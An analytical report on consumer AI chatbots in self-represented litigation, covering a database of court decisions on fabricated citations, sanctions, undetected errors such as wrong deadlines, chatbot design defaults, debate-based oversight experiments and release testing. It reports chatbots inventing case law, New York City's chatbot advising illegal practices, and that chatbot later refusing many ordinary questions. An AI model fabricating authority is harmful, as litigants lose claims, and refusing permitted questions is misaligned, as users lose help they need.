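The records also leave out people who asked a chatbot about a dispute and never sued. Some will have learned that their claim was too late or too weak. Others may have dropped a good claim because the chatbot got the time limit wrong. Some will have settled after sending a letter they wrote with AI's help, as several Reddit users in the study by Owens and colleagues did.

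Least is known about defendants, because Shah and Levy's detector test, Cohen-Sasson's comparison and the Stanford study all examined complaints, which only the person suing writes. Researchers could run similar tests on the answers that tenants and debtors file in state courts, and check whether the share of cases ending in default judgment has fallen. To include the people who never respond, they would have to start from a list of everyone sued.

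## Invented citations and how courts penalise them

Court statistics rarely show whether an AI error affected a case, but judges sometimes describe such errors in their decisions. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects these decisions in a public database called AI Hallucination Cases. Most of the decisions involve fabricated citations, and most of the American ones involve people without lawyers.

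### How a case gets into the database

To qualify, a decision must discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and the court must find or imply that a party relied on invented material. An accusation by the other side is not normally enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. The court need not have penalised anyone. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software, and covers the United States best because its court information is easier to get.

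By 23 November 2026 the database held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries. Vaquill, a legal data company, downloaded it on 12 October and counted 1,492 American entries. Of these, 885 (59%) involved self-represented people and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, write that the self-represented share has risen every year, but it has hardly changed recently. It was about 58% in October 2025 and, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), about 60% in June 2026.

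The number of new decisions fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that better AI models are largely responsible. The real fall may be smaller, because decisions take time to reach the database. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but contained only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions.

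Models have not improved steadily either. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. With GPT-3.5, around 25% of the citations were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Models released since then may explain why the court figures are now falling.

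### How over-represented self-represented people are

If self-represented people account for 60% of the American entries and lawyers for 40%, the odds that an entry involves a self-represented person are 1.5 to one. About 17% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, have a self-represented party, so the odds there are about 0.2 to one. Dividing the first odds by the second shows that, by this calculation, a case with a self-represented party is about seven times as likely to appear in the database as one in which everyone has a lawyer.

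The answer changes completely with the cases chosen for comparison.

| Comparison group | Share with a self-represented party | Resulting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Federal civil cases, without prisoners' cases | 17% | 7 |
| All federal civil cases | 30% | 3.5 |
| Federal appeals | 50% | 1.5 |
| State civil cases | about 75% | 0.5 |

The last row reverses the conclusion but is no more reliable than the first. Many self-represented people in state courts never respond to the lawsuit, so they file nothing that could cite a fake case.

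Counting sides instead of cases moves the figure the other way. When one side of a federal case has no lawyer, the other side usually has one, so 100 cases would have about 17 self-represented sides and 183 represented ones. On that basis, a self-represented side is about 16 times as likely to appear as a represented one.

A fairer comparison would use cases from the same courts. The 50 newest entries in an April 2026 version of Charlotin's database include 46 from the United States. Of these, 36 came from federal courts, seven from state appeal courts and only three from state trial courts, which hear most American civil cases. Of the 36 federal entries, 24 involved self-represented people and 12 involved lawyers. Compared with federal cases alone, that gives a ratio of about ten, or about five if prisoners' cases are included. The sample is small, but it suggests that self-represented people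 are heavily over-represented among the federal entries.

Some of this difference reflects how often each group uses AI. In the Stanford study of state courts, signs of AI were about twice as common in self-represented people's complaints in Santa Clara County as in lawyers' complaints. If the gap is similar in federal court, heavier use alone would account for a factor of about two.

Citations are also checked unevenly. A self-represented person in federal court usually faces a lawyer who has a paid legal database and a good reason to look up every citation, while a lawyer whose opponent is self-represented may get much less scrutiny. Some judges suspect AI use but do not investigate. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a judge warned a self-represented plaintiff without establishing whether the brief contained invented material, and Charlotin's checking software then found at least two examples.

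The database probably misses most invented citations. If litigants filed briefs with ten unchecked citations from GPT-5.1, and each citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being fake, about half of the briefs would contain at least one fake. The true share is probably lower, because fakes tend to cluster in the same documents and many people do some checking. But the 885 entries cover several years and every kind of American court, and they equal only about 2% of the 41,490 new federal cases involving self-represented people other than prisoners in the 2025 fiscal year alone.

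Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." That fairly describes the cases courts have written about, but nobody knows how many fake citations went unnoticed.

### Which lawyers filed invented citations

Legal training is not enough to prevent these errors, as many lawyers appear in the database. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to early October 2025, and looked up the size of each firm. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices, 40% had two to 25 lawyers, and only two firms had more than 1,000.

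Lawyers in small practices have the same basic qualification as those in large firms, but they often have less time and fewer staff. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads, health problems and caring responsibilities. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers blamed their failure to check on a lack of time.

The 90% figure also has a base-rate problem, because Pfefferkorn did not compare it with small firms' share of court work. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn acknowledges, so they would account for many of these cases even if they were no more careless than large firms. Large firms may also catch more fakes before filing, since a junior lawyer or librarian can check a colleague's brief.

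Paying for a specialist tool did not always prevent invented citations. The AI tool was named in only 34 of the 114 cases. Half of those involved ChatGPT, but six involved products from Westlaw, a paid legal research service.

Access to a full legal database still makes checking easier. A lookup on CourtListener, the free American database, missed 132 genuine citations in the test material used by Liu and colleagues. A litigant who relied on it might delete a genuine authority, while a lawyer with a subscription could confirm that the case exists. Canada's free database is more complete, and a tribunal there said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

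Catching an invented citation seems to depend less on legal skill than on whether someone checks. A litigant who knows that chatbots invent cases, and who has a free hour and a good database, could check citations nearly as well as a lawyer, but would still struggle to notice a missing defence. The gap between lawyers and laypeople is therefore probably narrower for invented citations than for most other errors, and penalties for invented citations are a poor guide to the size of the gap for those other errors.

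### Warnings, fines and lost claims

Most self-represented people in the database got a warning or no recorded consequence. The table covers the 46 American entries from the nine-day April 2026 sample.

| Most serious outcome recorded | Self-represented people | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 |
| Warning or admonishment | 16 | 4 |
| Order to explain | 2 | 5 |
| Struck filing, costs or other penalty | 2 | 5 |
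| Dismissal of a claim or case | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 14 |

An order to explain is an early step, so some of those seven people may have received a heavier penalty later. Judges penalised lawyers more often in this small sample, but four of the 32 self-represented people lost their claims because their cases were dismissed.

Courts fine self-represented people less often than lawyers. Strom (2026) reports in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* that by March 2026, at least 24 self-represented people in the United States had received a financial penalty after litigating with AI, more than half of them since December. Of the 587 entries for lawyers that Vaquill counted in October, 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000.

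Charlotin told Strom that invented material is often only one factor in a penalty, and that many of the people fined are "vexatious litigants", meaning they sue repeatedly without good grounds. The largest award against a self-represented person at that time was more than $66,000 in legal fees; the defendants' law firm had asked for more than $210,000. The plaintiff had sued over the rights to internet addresses such as "a.com" and, according to the judge, filed duplicate motions and kept citing fake cases even after apologising for earlier ones.

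Judges in New York's state courts have been gentler with people who are not lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that they dealt with false material in at least 13 cases in the year to February 2026. Six of these involved self-represented people, and the judges did not impose big fines on them. One litigant explained that he had no access to specialised legal resources. Six cases are too few to establish a general policy, and the judges were lenient about the penalty rather than the standard. *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* (Soliman, 2026) reports that a court in Brooklyn said it expects self-represented people to follow the same rules on AI as lawyers.

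Courts can respond very differently to similar errors. In *Suday v. Suday*, a Texas appeals court could find almost none of the cases cited in a self-represented person's supplemental brief. It still considered the merits of the appeal and issued only a caution, according to Charlotin's summary. Judges on the same court can also disagree. When a lawyer's brief contained many false citations, most of the judges on a federal appeals panel in Chicago only reminded the lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.

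Liu and colleagues warn that people who face large sanctions and have no reliable way to check citations may stop using AI altogether. If they did, they would also lose the correct answers it gives.

### When the penalty differs from the damage

A litigant can receive a large penalty for an error that did not change the result. Jonathan Karlen, a Missouri business owner, was appealing a judgment that he and other defendants owed an employee, Molly Kruse, more than $311,000 in unpaid wages, interest and legal fees, according to News From The States. He represented himself but paid an online "consultant" less than 1% of what a lawyer would have charged to write the brief. The consultant claimed to be a lawyer licensed in California, and Karlen said he did not know the consultant would use AI.

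In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), only two of the 24 case citations in Karlen's brief were genuine, and neither supported Karlen's argument. The fakes included *Smith v. ABC Corporation* and *Jones v. XYZ Company*, names that might have made even a layperson suspicious. The Missouri Court of Appeals dismissed the appeal and ordered Karlen to pay Kruse $10,000 in damages for filing a frivolous appeal, a payment that news reports wrongly called a fine. Legal Newsline reports that in a later Missouri appeal, the court cited Karlen's case, dismissed the appeal and again awarded $10,000.

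Karlen would probably have lost the $311,000 even without the fake citations. His brief broke several other rules, and the Missouri Court of Appeals said the missing appendix alone was enough for dismissal. More importantly, the judges thought even a properly written appeal would have failed. Karlen had stopped using a lawyer during the summary judgment stage and had not responded properly to Kruse's list of undisputed facts. The trial court therefore treated those facts as admitted, and Kruse won without a trial.

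Nothing in the opinion suggests that AI caused this earlier mistake. But a chatbot could easily lead someone to make the same mistake by drafting a heartfelt letter to the judge instead of a numbered response to each fact. The letter would contain no fake case to alert the judge that a chatbot was involved.

Oscar Brownfield was fined for citing fictitious cases but kept his claim. A substitute teacher and wrestling coach in Oklahoma, he says his school district illegally removed him after he complained of discrimination against female athletes. With AI's help, he filed a motion asking the court to punish the district's lawyers for making false claims. The lawyers found that the motion cited fictitious cases and asked for $7,000 to cover their time. The judge fined him $500, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). Before the fine,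 he had spent $1,800 on a certificate course about AI errors and ethics. In April 2026 he was preparing for trial.

According to Charlotin, Oregon's appeals court dismissed Kelly Bartholomew's challenge to a decision by the state's utility regulator because Bartholomew had cited three cases that do not exist. In an Alabama case, *Staley v. City of Elba*, the plaintiff also cited three invented cases. The judge did not sanction the plaintiff for this but dismissed the lawsuit because the complaint did not state a valid claim.

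Both people lost their cases, but only Bartholomew's loss was a penalty for the citations. How much harm the citations did depends on whether Bartholomew's challenge would otherwise have succeeded, so the loss from the error itself (L in the formula) could be an entire claim or almost nothing.

A fake citation can also harm a litigant's case beyond any penalty. In a Michigan case, a judge refused to consider a "Legal Analysis Report" that a self-represented plaintiff had produced with ChatGPT, because it contained false citations and misstated the law. This meant the judge didn't consider any sound arguments in the report either. A judge who has found one fake citation may read the person's later filings with more suspicion.

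### Errors that courts do not see

An invented case is the easiest AI error to prove. A judge's clerk can search for it without knowing anything about the dispute, and the search usually settles whether the case exists. The litigant has also signed the filing that cites it, and the opponent gains by pointing it out. In *Bryan Garner on Words*, Garner calls *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made AI citations notorious, "the easy case" because wholesale fabrication is simple to catch.

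A real case that does not support the argument is harder to spot than an invented one. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that such a case passes a database check, and a quick look may confirm that it concerns a related area of law. AI checkers have similar difficulty. Most of those that Liu and colleagues tested found over 80% of the non-existent cases, but the weaker ones found only around half of the misquotations and misstatements.

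Errors that courts can detect easily are more likely to appear in the database. Of the 32 entries involving self-represented litigants in the April sample, 28 included at least one fabrication, 14 a misrepresentation and one a repealed law. None included a missed defence or deadline, because Charlotin tracks only invented and false material.

Subtler errors may already be replacing invented citations. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. These errors at least appear in a document that a judge reads.

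Much bad advice never comes to a court's attention. A tenant who believes a chatbot's wrong deadline may file nothing, and the court will record an ordinary default judgment. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. A lawyer might notice such an argument before filing it, but a litigant without a lawyer may not recognise the problem even after losing.

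Suppose that chatbots give 100 litigants an invented case and another 100 the wrong deadline. If judges mention one in ten of the invented cases in their decisions and none of the wrong deadlines, the public record will contain ten errors, all fake citations, even though the people given the wrong deadline may have lost far more.

This also limits what we can learn from the falling numbers in 2026. A model that stops inventing cases will lead to fewer entries in the database, even if it misses deadlines and defences as often as before. Its users may be less likely to notice those omissions, because every citation they look up will be real.

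## Product design and default settings for users who cannot check

Courts penalise a fake citation only after someone has filed it, but the companies and courts that run chatbots can act earlier by changing how the chatbots answer. Much depends on the default settings, because people who do not know what could go wrong have little reason to look for a safer option.

Each design choice affects a different part of the formula for the net value of AI, and each one costs someone money, takes up their time or leaves them with less help.

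| Design choice | What it mainly changes | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Chance of noticing an error (d) | Users, who have to check or do without |
| Refusal | Whether people can use AI at all | People with no other help |
| Clarifying questions | Error rate (e) | Users, in time and patience |
| Abstention | Error rate (e) | Users who get no answer on that point |
| Links to sources | Chance of noticing an error (d) | Users, who have to read them |
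| Narrow tool built on local forms | Error rate (e) | The court, charity or company that maintains it |
| Hand-over to a person | Chance of catching an error (d) where the loss (L) is largest | Whoever pays for that person's time |

### Warnings and refusals

A warning is easy to add, so it is a tempting response when a chatbot gives bad advice. In autumn 2023, New York City released a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that when journalists tested it in 2024, it said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could reject tenants with housing vouchers and shops could refuse cash, all of which are illegal.

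The city kept the chatbot running with stronger warnings on its page, telling users to double-check every answer and not to treat any as legal advice, but the chatbot was still encouraging illegal behaviour (THE CITY, 2024). The warnings left the checking to business owners, many of whom were presumably asking because they did not know the rules.

Experiments offer somewhat more support for warnings. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises research finding that simple disclaimers that stay on screen can be effective. It also describes designs that mark uncertain words or withhold the direct answer. These designs made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but often took more time and did not reliably make people better at telling good answers from bad ones.

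A warning that makes people doubt every answer equally only makes them use the chatbot less. For the litigant in the earlier example, right answers add 4.8 per use and unnoticed errors subtract 3.2. If a warning led this litigant to discard one answer in ten at random, it would prevent a loss of 0.32 but give up a gain of 0.48. The warning would help only if it made the litigant more than one and a half times as likely to discard an error they would otherwise have missed as to discard a right answer.

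People with legal problems do not seem to expect much from warnings. For a report by Stanford Law School students (2024), 43 American adults tried a chatbot in late 2023 on a fictional eviction notice and rated possible improvements from 0 to 6. Warnings averaged 3.9, while a list of websites with more information averaged 5.3. A few participants said they did not trust the chatbot but took specific facts from it for granted, such as the number of days a local law allowed. A general warning does not show people that they should check the number of days. The students suggest putting labels next to doubtful statements instead, which would work if the system could identify them.

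An assistant that refused all legal questions would make no errors in answering them, but it would also withhold every correct answer. In the example, a ban would leave the litigant worse off by 1.6 per use and the lawyer by 0.5, so the litigant, who loses more from errors, would also lose more from the ban.

Limiting the questions a chatbot will answer can do the most harm to people who have trouble phrasing them. After the bad publicity, New York appeared to limit its chatbot in this way. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot did not answer 23 of 48 questions it should have answered. The auditors got nothing useful when they asked for "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but got a detailed answer after putting the last few words in the usual order. They warn that people who have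 learning disabilities or speak English as a second language may suffer most.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable". The Markup reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February, after spending nearly $600,000 on building its foundations alone.

### Clarifying questions, abstention and stated confidence

A chatbot that asks when a debtor last paid doesn't have to guess whether the debt is too old to sue over, but a badly chosen question can make its answer worse. In the LexPilot experiments on Chinese court cases with decisive facts missing, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5's agreement with the courts rose from 0.431 to 0.557 after questions that recovered those facts, but fell to 0.386 after questions that missed them. Even with two tries, the model asked no useful question in about a quarter of cases.

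Users also lose patience with questions. Participants in the Stanford interviews, who were given invented problems, sent an average of only 1.6 messages, though a real tenant would have more reason to persist. A short form at the start could collect the facts that matter in almost every case, such as the state, the date the papers arrived and the date of any hearing. Participants rated the idea of a location picker 4.8 out of 6.

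When the user does not have the missing fact, the model should abstain, either by declining to answer or by asking for the information it needs. Lou and Shin cite Joren and colleagues (2025), who found that leading commercial models often made up an answer when they had too little information, and grew more confident when given more information that was still not enough. A tenant who adds three pages about the landlord but leaves out the date of the notice could therefore get a more confident answer that is no more reliable.

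A chatbot that abstains can still tell the user which fact to look for. For example, it could tell a Californian debtor that the claim is probably too late if the last payment was more than four years before the collector sued, and probably in time otherwise.

A chatbot could also show a confidence rating with each answer. *PaperTrail* mentions a laboratory study in which highlighting the model's confidence helped users catch errors. This can work only if the ratings are lower for wrong answers. Ratings like Meta AI's in the Indian contract law test, which were high even for wrong answers, would mislead people. Before showing such ratings to the public, a company should confirm that answers about legal deadlines rated at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

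### Explanations and linked sources

Chatbots usually explain their answers, which might give users something to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. The researchers prepared the chatbot's answers in advance to control whether each was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

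Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links made them less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, though the second effect was smaller than with explanations. Both features also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. A litigant's follow-up question might have brought out a fact the chatbot needed.

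People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did, and users will have this clue even less often if newer models contradict themselves less.

A link to Florida's eviction statute would let a user see that an answer gives the wrong number of days, but links do little to help users notice that an answer relies on the wrong state's law or leaves out a defence.

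Links to sources help only if users open them. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which participants rarely did. In the Stanford interviews, nobody used the button in Google's Bard chatbot that compared its answer with a web search. A better default would show the relevant sentence of the statute beside the claim it supports, so users wouldn't have to click anything.

Even people who look things up may miss the error. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. They were right 73% to 74% of the time, but would have been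 right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer.

Half of the freelancers also received a GPT-4-written list of points to research. The list did not help, perhaps because only about 40% of its suggestions would, in experts' judgment, steer a non-expert usefully. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and did about as well, at 73%. Two of the ten did better than all 106 freelancers, and two did worse than nearly all the freelancers.

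GPT-4 is an old model, and the researchers reworded questions so that nobody could find the answers by searching directly. But the likely cause of the result, confirmation bias, does not depend on the model. People who start with an answer tend to count anything that fits it as support. A tenant who confirms one statement in a chatbot's advice may trust the rest too much.

### Showing both sides

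One way to counter this bias is to show users the case against an answer as well as the case for it. AI safety researchers study a version of this called debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Debate is meant to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and a litigant judging a chatbot's answers is in a similar position.

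Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose the true statement 41% of the time before reading a debate and 58% afterwards. The first figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the researchers ensured that about half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic. When people instead questioned a single AI adviser that defended one assigned answer, their accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

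*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 better with debate than with a single adviser. The benefit was largest for people who already accepted the scientific consensus and smaller for those who had the most to correct.

An accuracy of 58% is still far too low for a decision about someone's home. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's judgments, giving more weight to the confident ones, accuracy reached 65%, but a litigant without a lawyer has no such group to consult. People's confidence was some guide to whether they were right. Of the judgments people made with at least 85% confidence after a debate, 75% were correct, compared with 61% of all judgments. Only 28% of judgments were that confident.

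The single adviser in these studies is also a weak baseline, because it argues for the wrong answer about half the time. Anyone who always believed it would do no better than guessing, whereas someone who always believes a good chatbot will usually be right. Recchia and colleagues tested a more realistic adviser in another experiment, in which 192 people each discussed four questions with a model that had got three of them right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest, but the difference could be due to chance, and neither group did better than the model's 75%.

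The people who read both arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. If it is confirmed, showing users both arguments could protect them from a model's mistakes without making them reject its right answers.

A debate also needs two competing answers, so a debtor who asks how to set up a payment plan will not see arguments about whether the debt is too old to sue over unless the chatbot raises the issue.

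A company could have a second model judge the arguments before the user sees anything. In tests by Carro and colleagues, reading debates made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. The company would therefore need to test the second model's judging too, especially in a free product that runs on a cheap model.

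### Narrow tools and Alaska's probate chatbot

A chatbot built for a single court can draw on that court's forms and guides, without having to deal with the rules of every court as a general chatbot does. Alaska's courts built one for probate, the process of transferring a dead person's property. It helps people learn how to probate an estate in Alaska, according to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*.

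The team planned to finish AVA in three months but needed more than 15, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026). Early versions went beyond the court's material. When asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, which does not exist. It also kept offering condolences, which the team removed after test users said they were tired of hearing how sorry everyone was.

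The team wrote 91 test questions, such as which form to use to transfer a dead relative's car. According to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast on court management, staff put each question to AVA, judged whether the answer was accurate and clear, and had the developer, LawDroid, improve the weak answers. Reviewing 91 answers by hand took too long to keep repeating, so the team cut the list to 16 questions, according to NBC News, or 15, according to the podcast. The shorter list included questions AVA had got wrong, complicated questions, and basic questions that people were likely to ask.

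A short list like this can show whether an old fault has come back, but it is weak evidence of general accuracy. If a chatbot answered all 16 of 16 randomly chosen questions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 17%, at the 95% confidence level. If it answered 91 out of 91 correctly, the limit would be about 3%. Testing a chatbot on the same questions its developers used to improve it also inflates its score. Thomson Reuters reports that another legal-help chatbot reached 99% accuracy after repeated testing and refinement. That figure would be most informative if the final questions were new to the chatbot and in litigants' own words.

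AVA costs about 11 cents to run for 20 questions in one configuration. Most of the effort goes into human review, and the court expects to keep checking as companies retire old models and release new ones.

The court also scaled back its plans for AVA. It had wanted AVA to listen to someone's situation and guide them through it, as staff at its self-help centre do. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, told NBC News that the team was not confident AVA could do this, because some of its answers were inaccurate or incomplete. The court released AVA in January 2026 as a guide to probate.

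Marz said the chatbot needed to be "100% accurate". No human helpline is that accurate, and people with no other source of help could benefit from a tool that isn't either. But people may trust a court's own chatbot more than ChatGPT and check it less, so a court has good reason to require it to be more accurate than a general chatbot.

A narrow tool can also run inside a general chatbot. In September 2026 Courtroom5, a company founded by two people who had each gone through a civil case without a lawyer, announced a free app within ChatGPT. It includes a calculator for court deadlines, initially in 15 states, and tools that assess a case and suggest next steps. *Courtroom5 Launches ChatGPT Enterprise Plugin* (Ebron, 2026) includes no test results, but a program that applies a fixed rule to a date should be more reliable than a model that answers from memory.

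However, users have to find and enable the app, and Ebron points out that ChatGPT may still answer from general knowledge unless they mention Courtroom5 by name. A tenant who does not know that chatbots get deadlines wrong is unlikely to take these steps. ChatGPT could protect more people by automatically sending every question about a court deadline to a tested calculator.

### Handing over to a person

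Some steps, such as deciding whether to sign a settlement, call for a person's judgment. The Stanford students suggest that a chatbot could respond to words such as "served" or "court date" by asking further questions and directing the user to a lawyer or legal aid office.

Legal aid organisations in the United States already turn away about half of the eligible people who come to them, so they could not review every answer, but they may not need to. Suppose one in ten of the litigant's questions concerns a step where an unnoticed error would cause a loss of 100, and an error on any other question would cause a loss of about 11, which keeps the average loss per error at 20. Those high-loss questions then account for half of the expected loss. If a legal aid worker reviewed only the answers to them and caught 90% of the errors, the expected loss per use would fall from 3.2 to 1.8.

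Referral works only if the trigger is narrow. A chatbot that referred everyone in a dispute with a company or institution would refer far too many people, since such disputes made up 44% of those in the Reddit accounts that Owens and colleagues studied. A trigger that relies on the user's own words would also miss people who do not know that the papers they received mean they have been sued. Asking everyone whether they have received anything from a court would identify more of them.

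A phone number is little use if nobody answers before the deadline. To know whether its referrals work, a company or court would have to count how many people reached someone in time, which is harder than counting the referrals themselves.

### One default setting for everyone or several

A company could give everyone the same strict default setting, under which the chatbot declines to answer whenever an error is reasonably likely and would seriously harm the user. The company would not need to know anything about the user, and the setting would protect people who would never think to choose a safer mode. But it would also take help away from people who have no alternative.

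The example roughly shows how much the right level of strictness varies. The table shows how likely an error must be before each user is better off without an answer. The three litigants differ only in how much a right answer improves on the help they already have.

| User | Gain from a right answer (g) | Better off without an answer if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 1 | 35% |
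| Litigant with good help elsewhere | 2 | 11% |
| Litigant in the earlier example | 6 | 27% |
| Litigant with almost no other help | 12 | 43% |

A litigant with almost no other help should accept more errors from an AI assistant than a lawyer should, despite being much worse at catching them. A setting strict enough for litigants who have good help elsewhere would withhold many answers that were probably right from those who have almost none.

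Settings that depend on the user's expertise avoid some of this, but the chatbot has to ask about that expertise or guess it. If it asks, anyone who wants a fuller answer can claim to be a lawyer. If it guesses from how people write, it may insult them or give them less help than they need, as an older Claude model did with the less educated users in tests by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. The Boston unemployment trial suggests that even a correct guess about education could protect the wrong people.

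The dispute matters less for features that would delay a lawyer by only a few seconds but might keep a litigant from losing a defence. A chatbot can ask all users which state they are in, show them the words of the statute behind a deadline, and look up every citation before displaying it.

Refusals and long interviews burden users more, and it makes more sense to base them on the user's situation than on the user's expertise. A chatbot could ask whether a hearing is coming up, whether the other side has a lawyer, and whether anyone else can look at the draft. These questions are not condescending, and users would gain little by lying. The last one also gives the chatbot some idea of what help the user would have without the chatbot, which it can't tell from the user's writing style.

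A company's written rules can be much stricter than its product. On 29 October 2025 OpenAI published a usage policy that bars people from using its services to give tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement from a licensed professional. After social media posts claimed that ChatGPT would stop answering legal questions, OpenAI said that the model's behaviour had not changed. The previous policy already contained a similar rule, and the update merged separate sets of rules and reworded them. Tenants could still describe an eviction to ChatGPT and ask what to do, so the policy did little to protect them from errors or to take help away.

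### What release tests should measure

New York's technology office told the city's auditors that its chatbot was more than 95% accurate, but its calculation left out some of the questions people asked. When all questions were included, the chatbot's accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%, according to the New York City Comptroller. The office also put negative feedback at about 2% of all responses, which treats everyone who gave no feedback as satisfied. Of the 70 people who gave feedback in July and August, 50 were unhappy.

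Seventy volunteers may not be typical users, but silence is an even worse measure when people cannot check the answers.

An average would be misleading even if the office had calculated it properly. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 95% of questions written in standard English but only half of those written in broken English, and one question in ten is in broken English. Its overall accuracy would be 90.5%, well within the range the auditors found.

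A test for litigants should therefore report results for the group that does worst. It should also use real people describing a case in their own words, because Lou and Shin argue that current legal benchmarks use questions experts have already cleaned up. Simulated users are cheaper but can be far too capable, as they were in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues.

Tests of a chatbot should mainly measure what users would do next, such as responding on time with the right defences, compared with similar people who used only their usual sources. People who give up partway have to count as failures. Otherwise, a chatbot could score higher by asking so many questions that the users who struggle most give up.

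Researchers should choose the groups before the test, because if they compare enough small groups afterwards, one will do badly by chance. Useful groups might include people with limited English, people with nobody to ask, and people who did badly on a different legal problem beforehand. A test needs nearly 400 people from each group using the chatbot, and as many using their usual sources, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share who respond correctly. A large company could afford this, but recruiting online would miss people who are rarely online.

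A company could then decline to release a version that left any of these groups worse off than their usual help did. Suppose 50% of people with limited English respond correctly using their usual help. With one version of a chatbot, 80% of all users respond correctly, but only 45% of this group do. With another version, the figures are 76% and 58%. The second is safer to release to the public, even though the first might look better on expert-written questions. This rule holds back a version that would help most people, so the company should also try to fix the first version's problem with limited English.

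Outside testers may be needed too, since a developer has little reason to publish bad results. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) describes a proposal by Neel Guha and colleagues for a neutral public body to do the testing if there is enough money. One candidate is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that already tests facial recognition. With less money, testers would concentrate on areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are most likely to turn to consumer chatbots.

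Any result applies only to the version tested. According to Liu and colleagues, free ChatGPT had gone through eight default models by late 2025, so a full trial of each would have meant more than two trials a year. A company could reserve full trials for major changes and use a shorter test for the rest. The shorter test would need new questions each time and enough people from the group that did worst before.

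## Who should be responsible for checking

Some wrong answers will reach users however carefully a company tests its chatbot. The user, the company, the court and the opponent could each catch some of them, but court rules on AI mostly make the user responsible for checking.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a way to allocate such duties in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. The party that could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", should therefore usually pay for it. If a $50 guard on a saw would prevent as many injuries as $500 worth of slower, more careful work, the manufacturer should pay for the injuries, because it will then fit the guard.

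In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff added that this party must be able to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, and act on the comparison. A litigant who does not know that chatbots invent cases cannot do this, even if looking up a case is easy.

The AI company can probably prevent the harm from fabricated citations at the lowest cost. At GPT-5.1's 6.57% rate of false citations, a user who spent five minutes looking up each citation would need about 76 minutes, on average, to find one fake. The company could build one automatic lookup that checks every user's citations before the answer appears. A court clerk or an opposing lawyer with a paid database can also find fakes quickly, but only after the litigant has filed them and may face a penalty.

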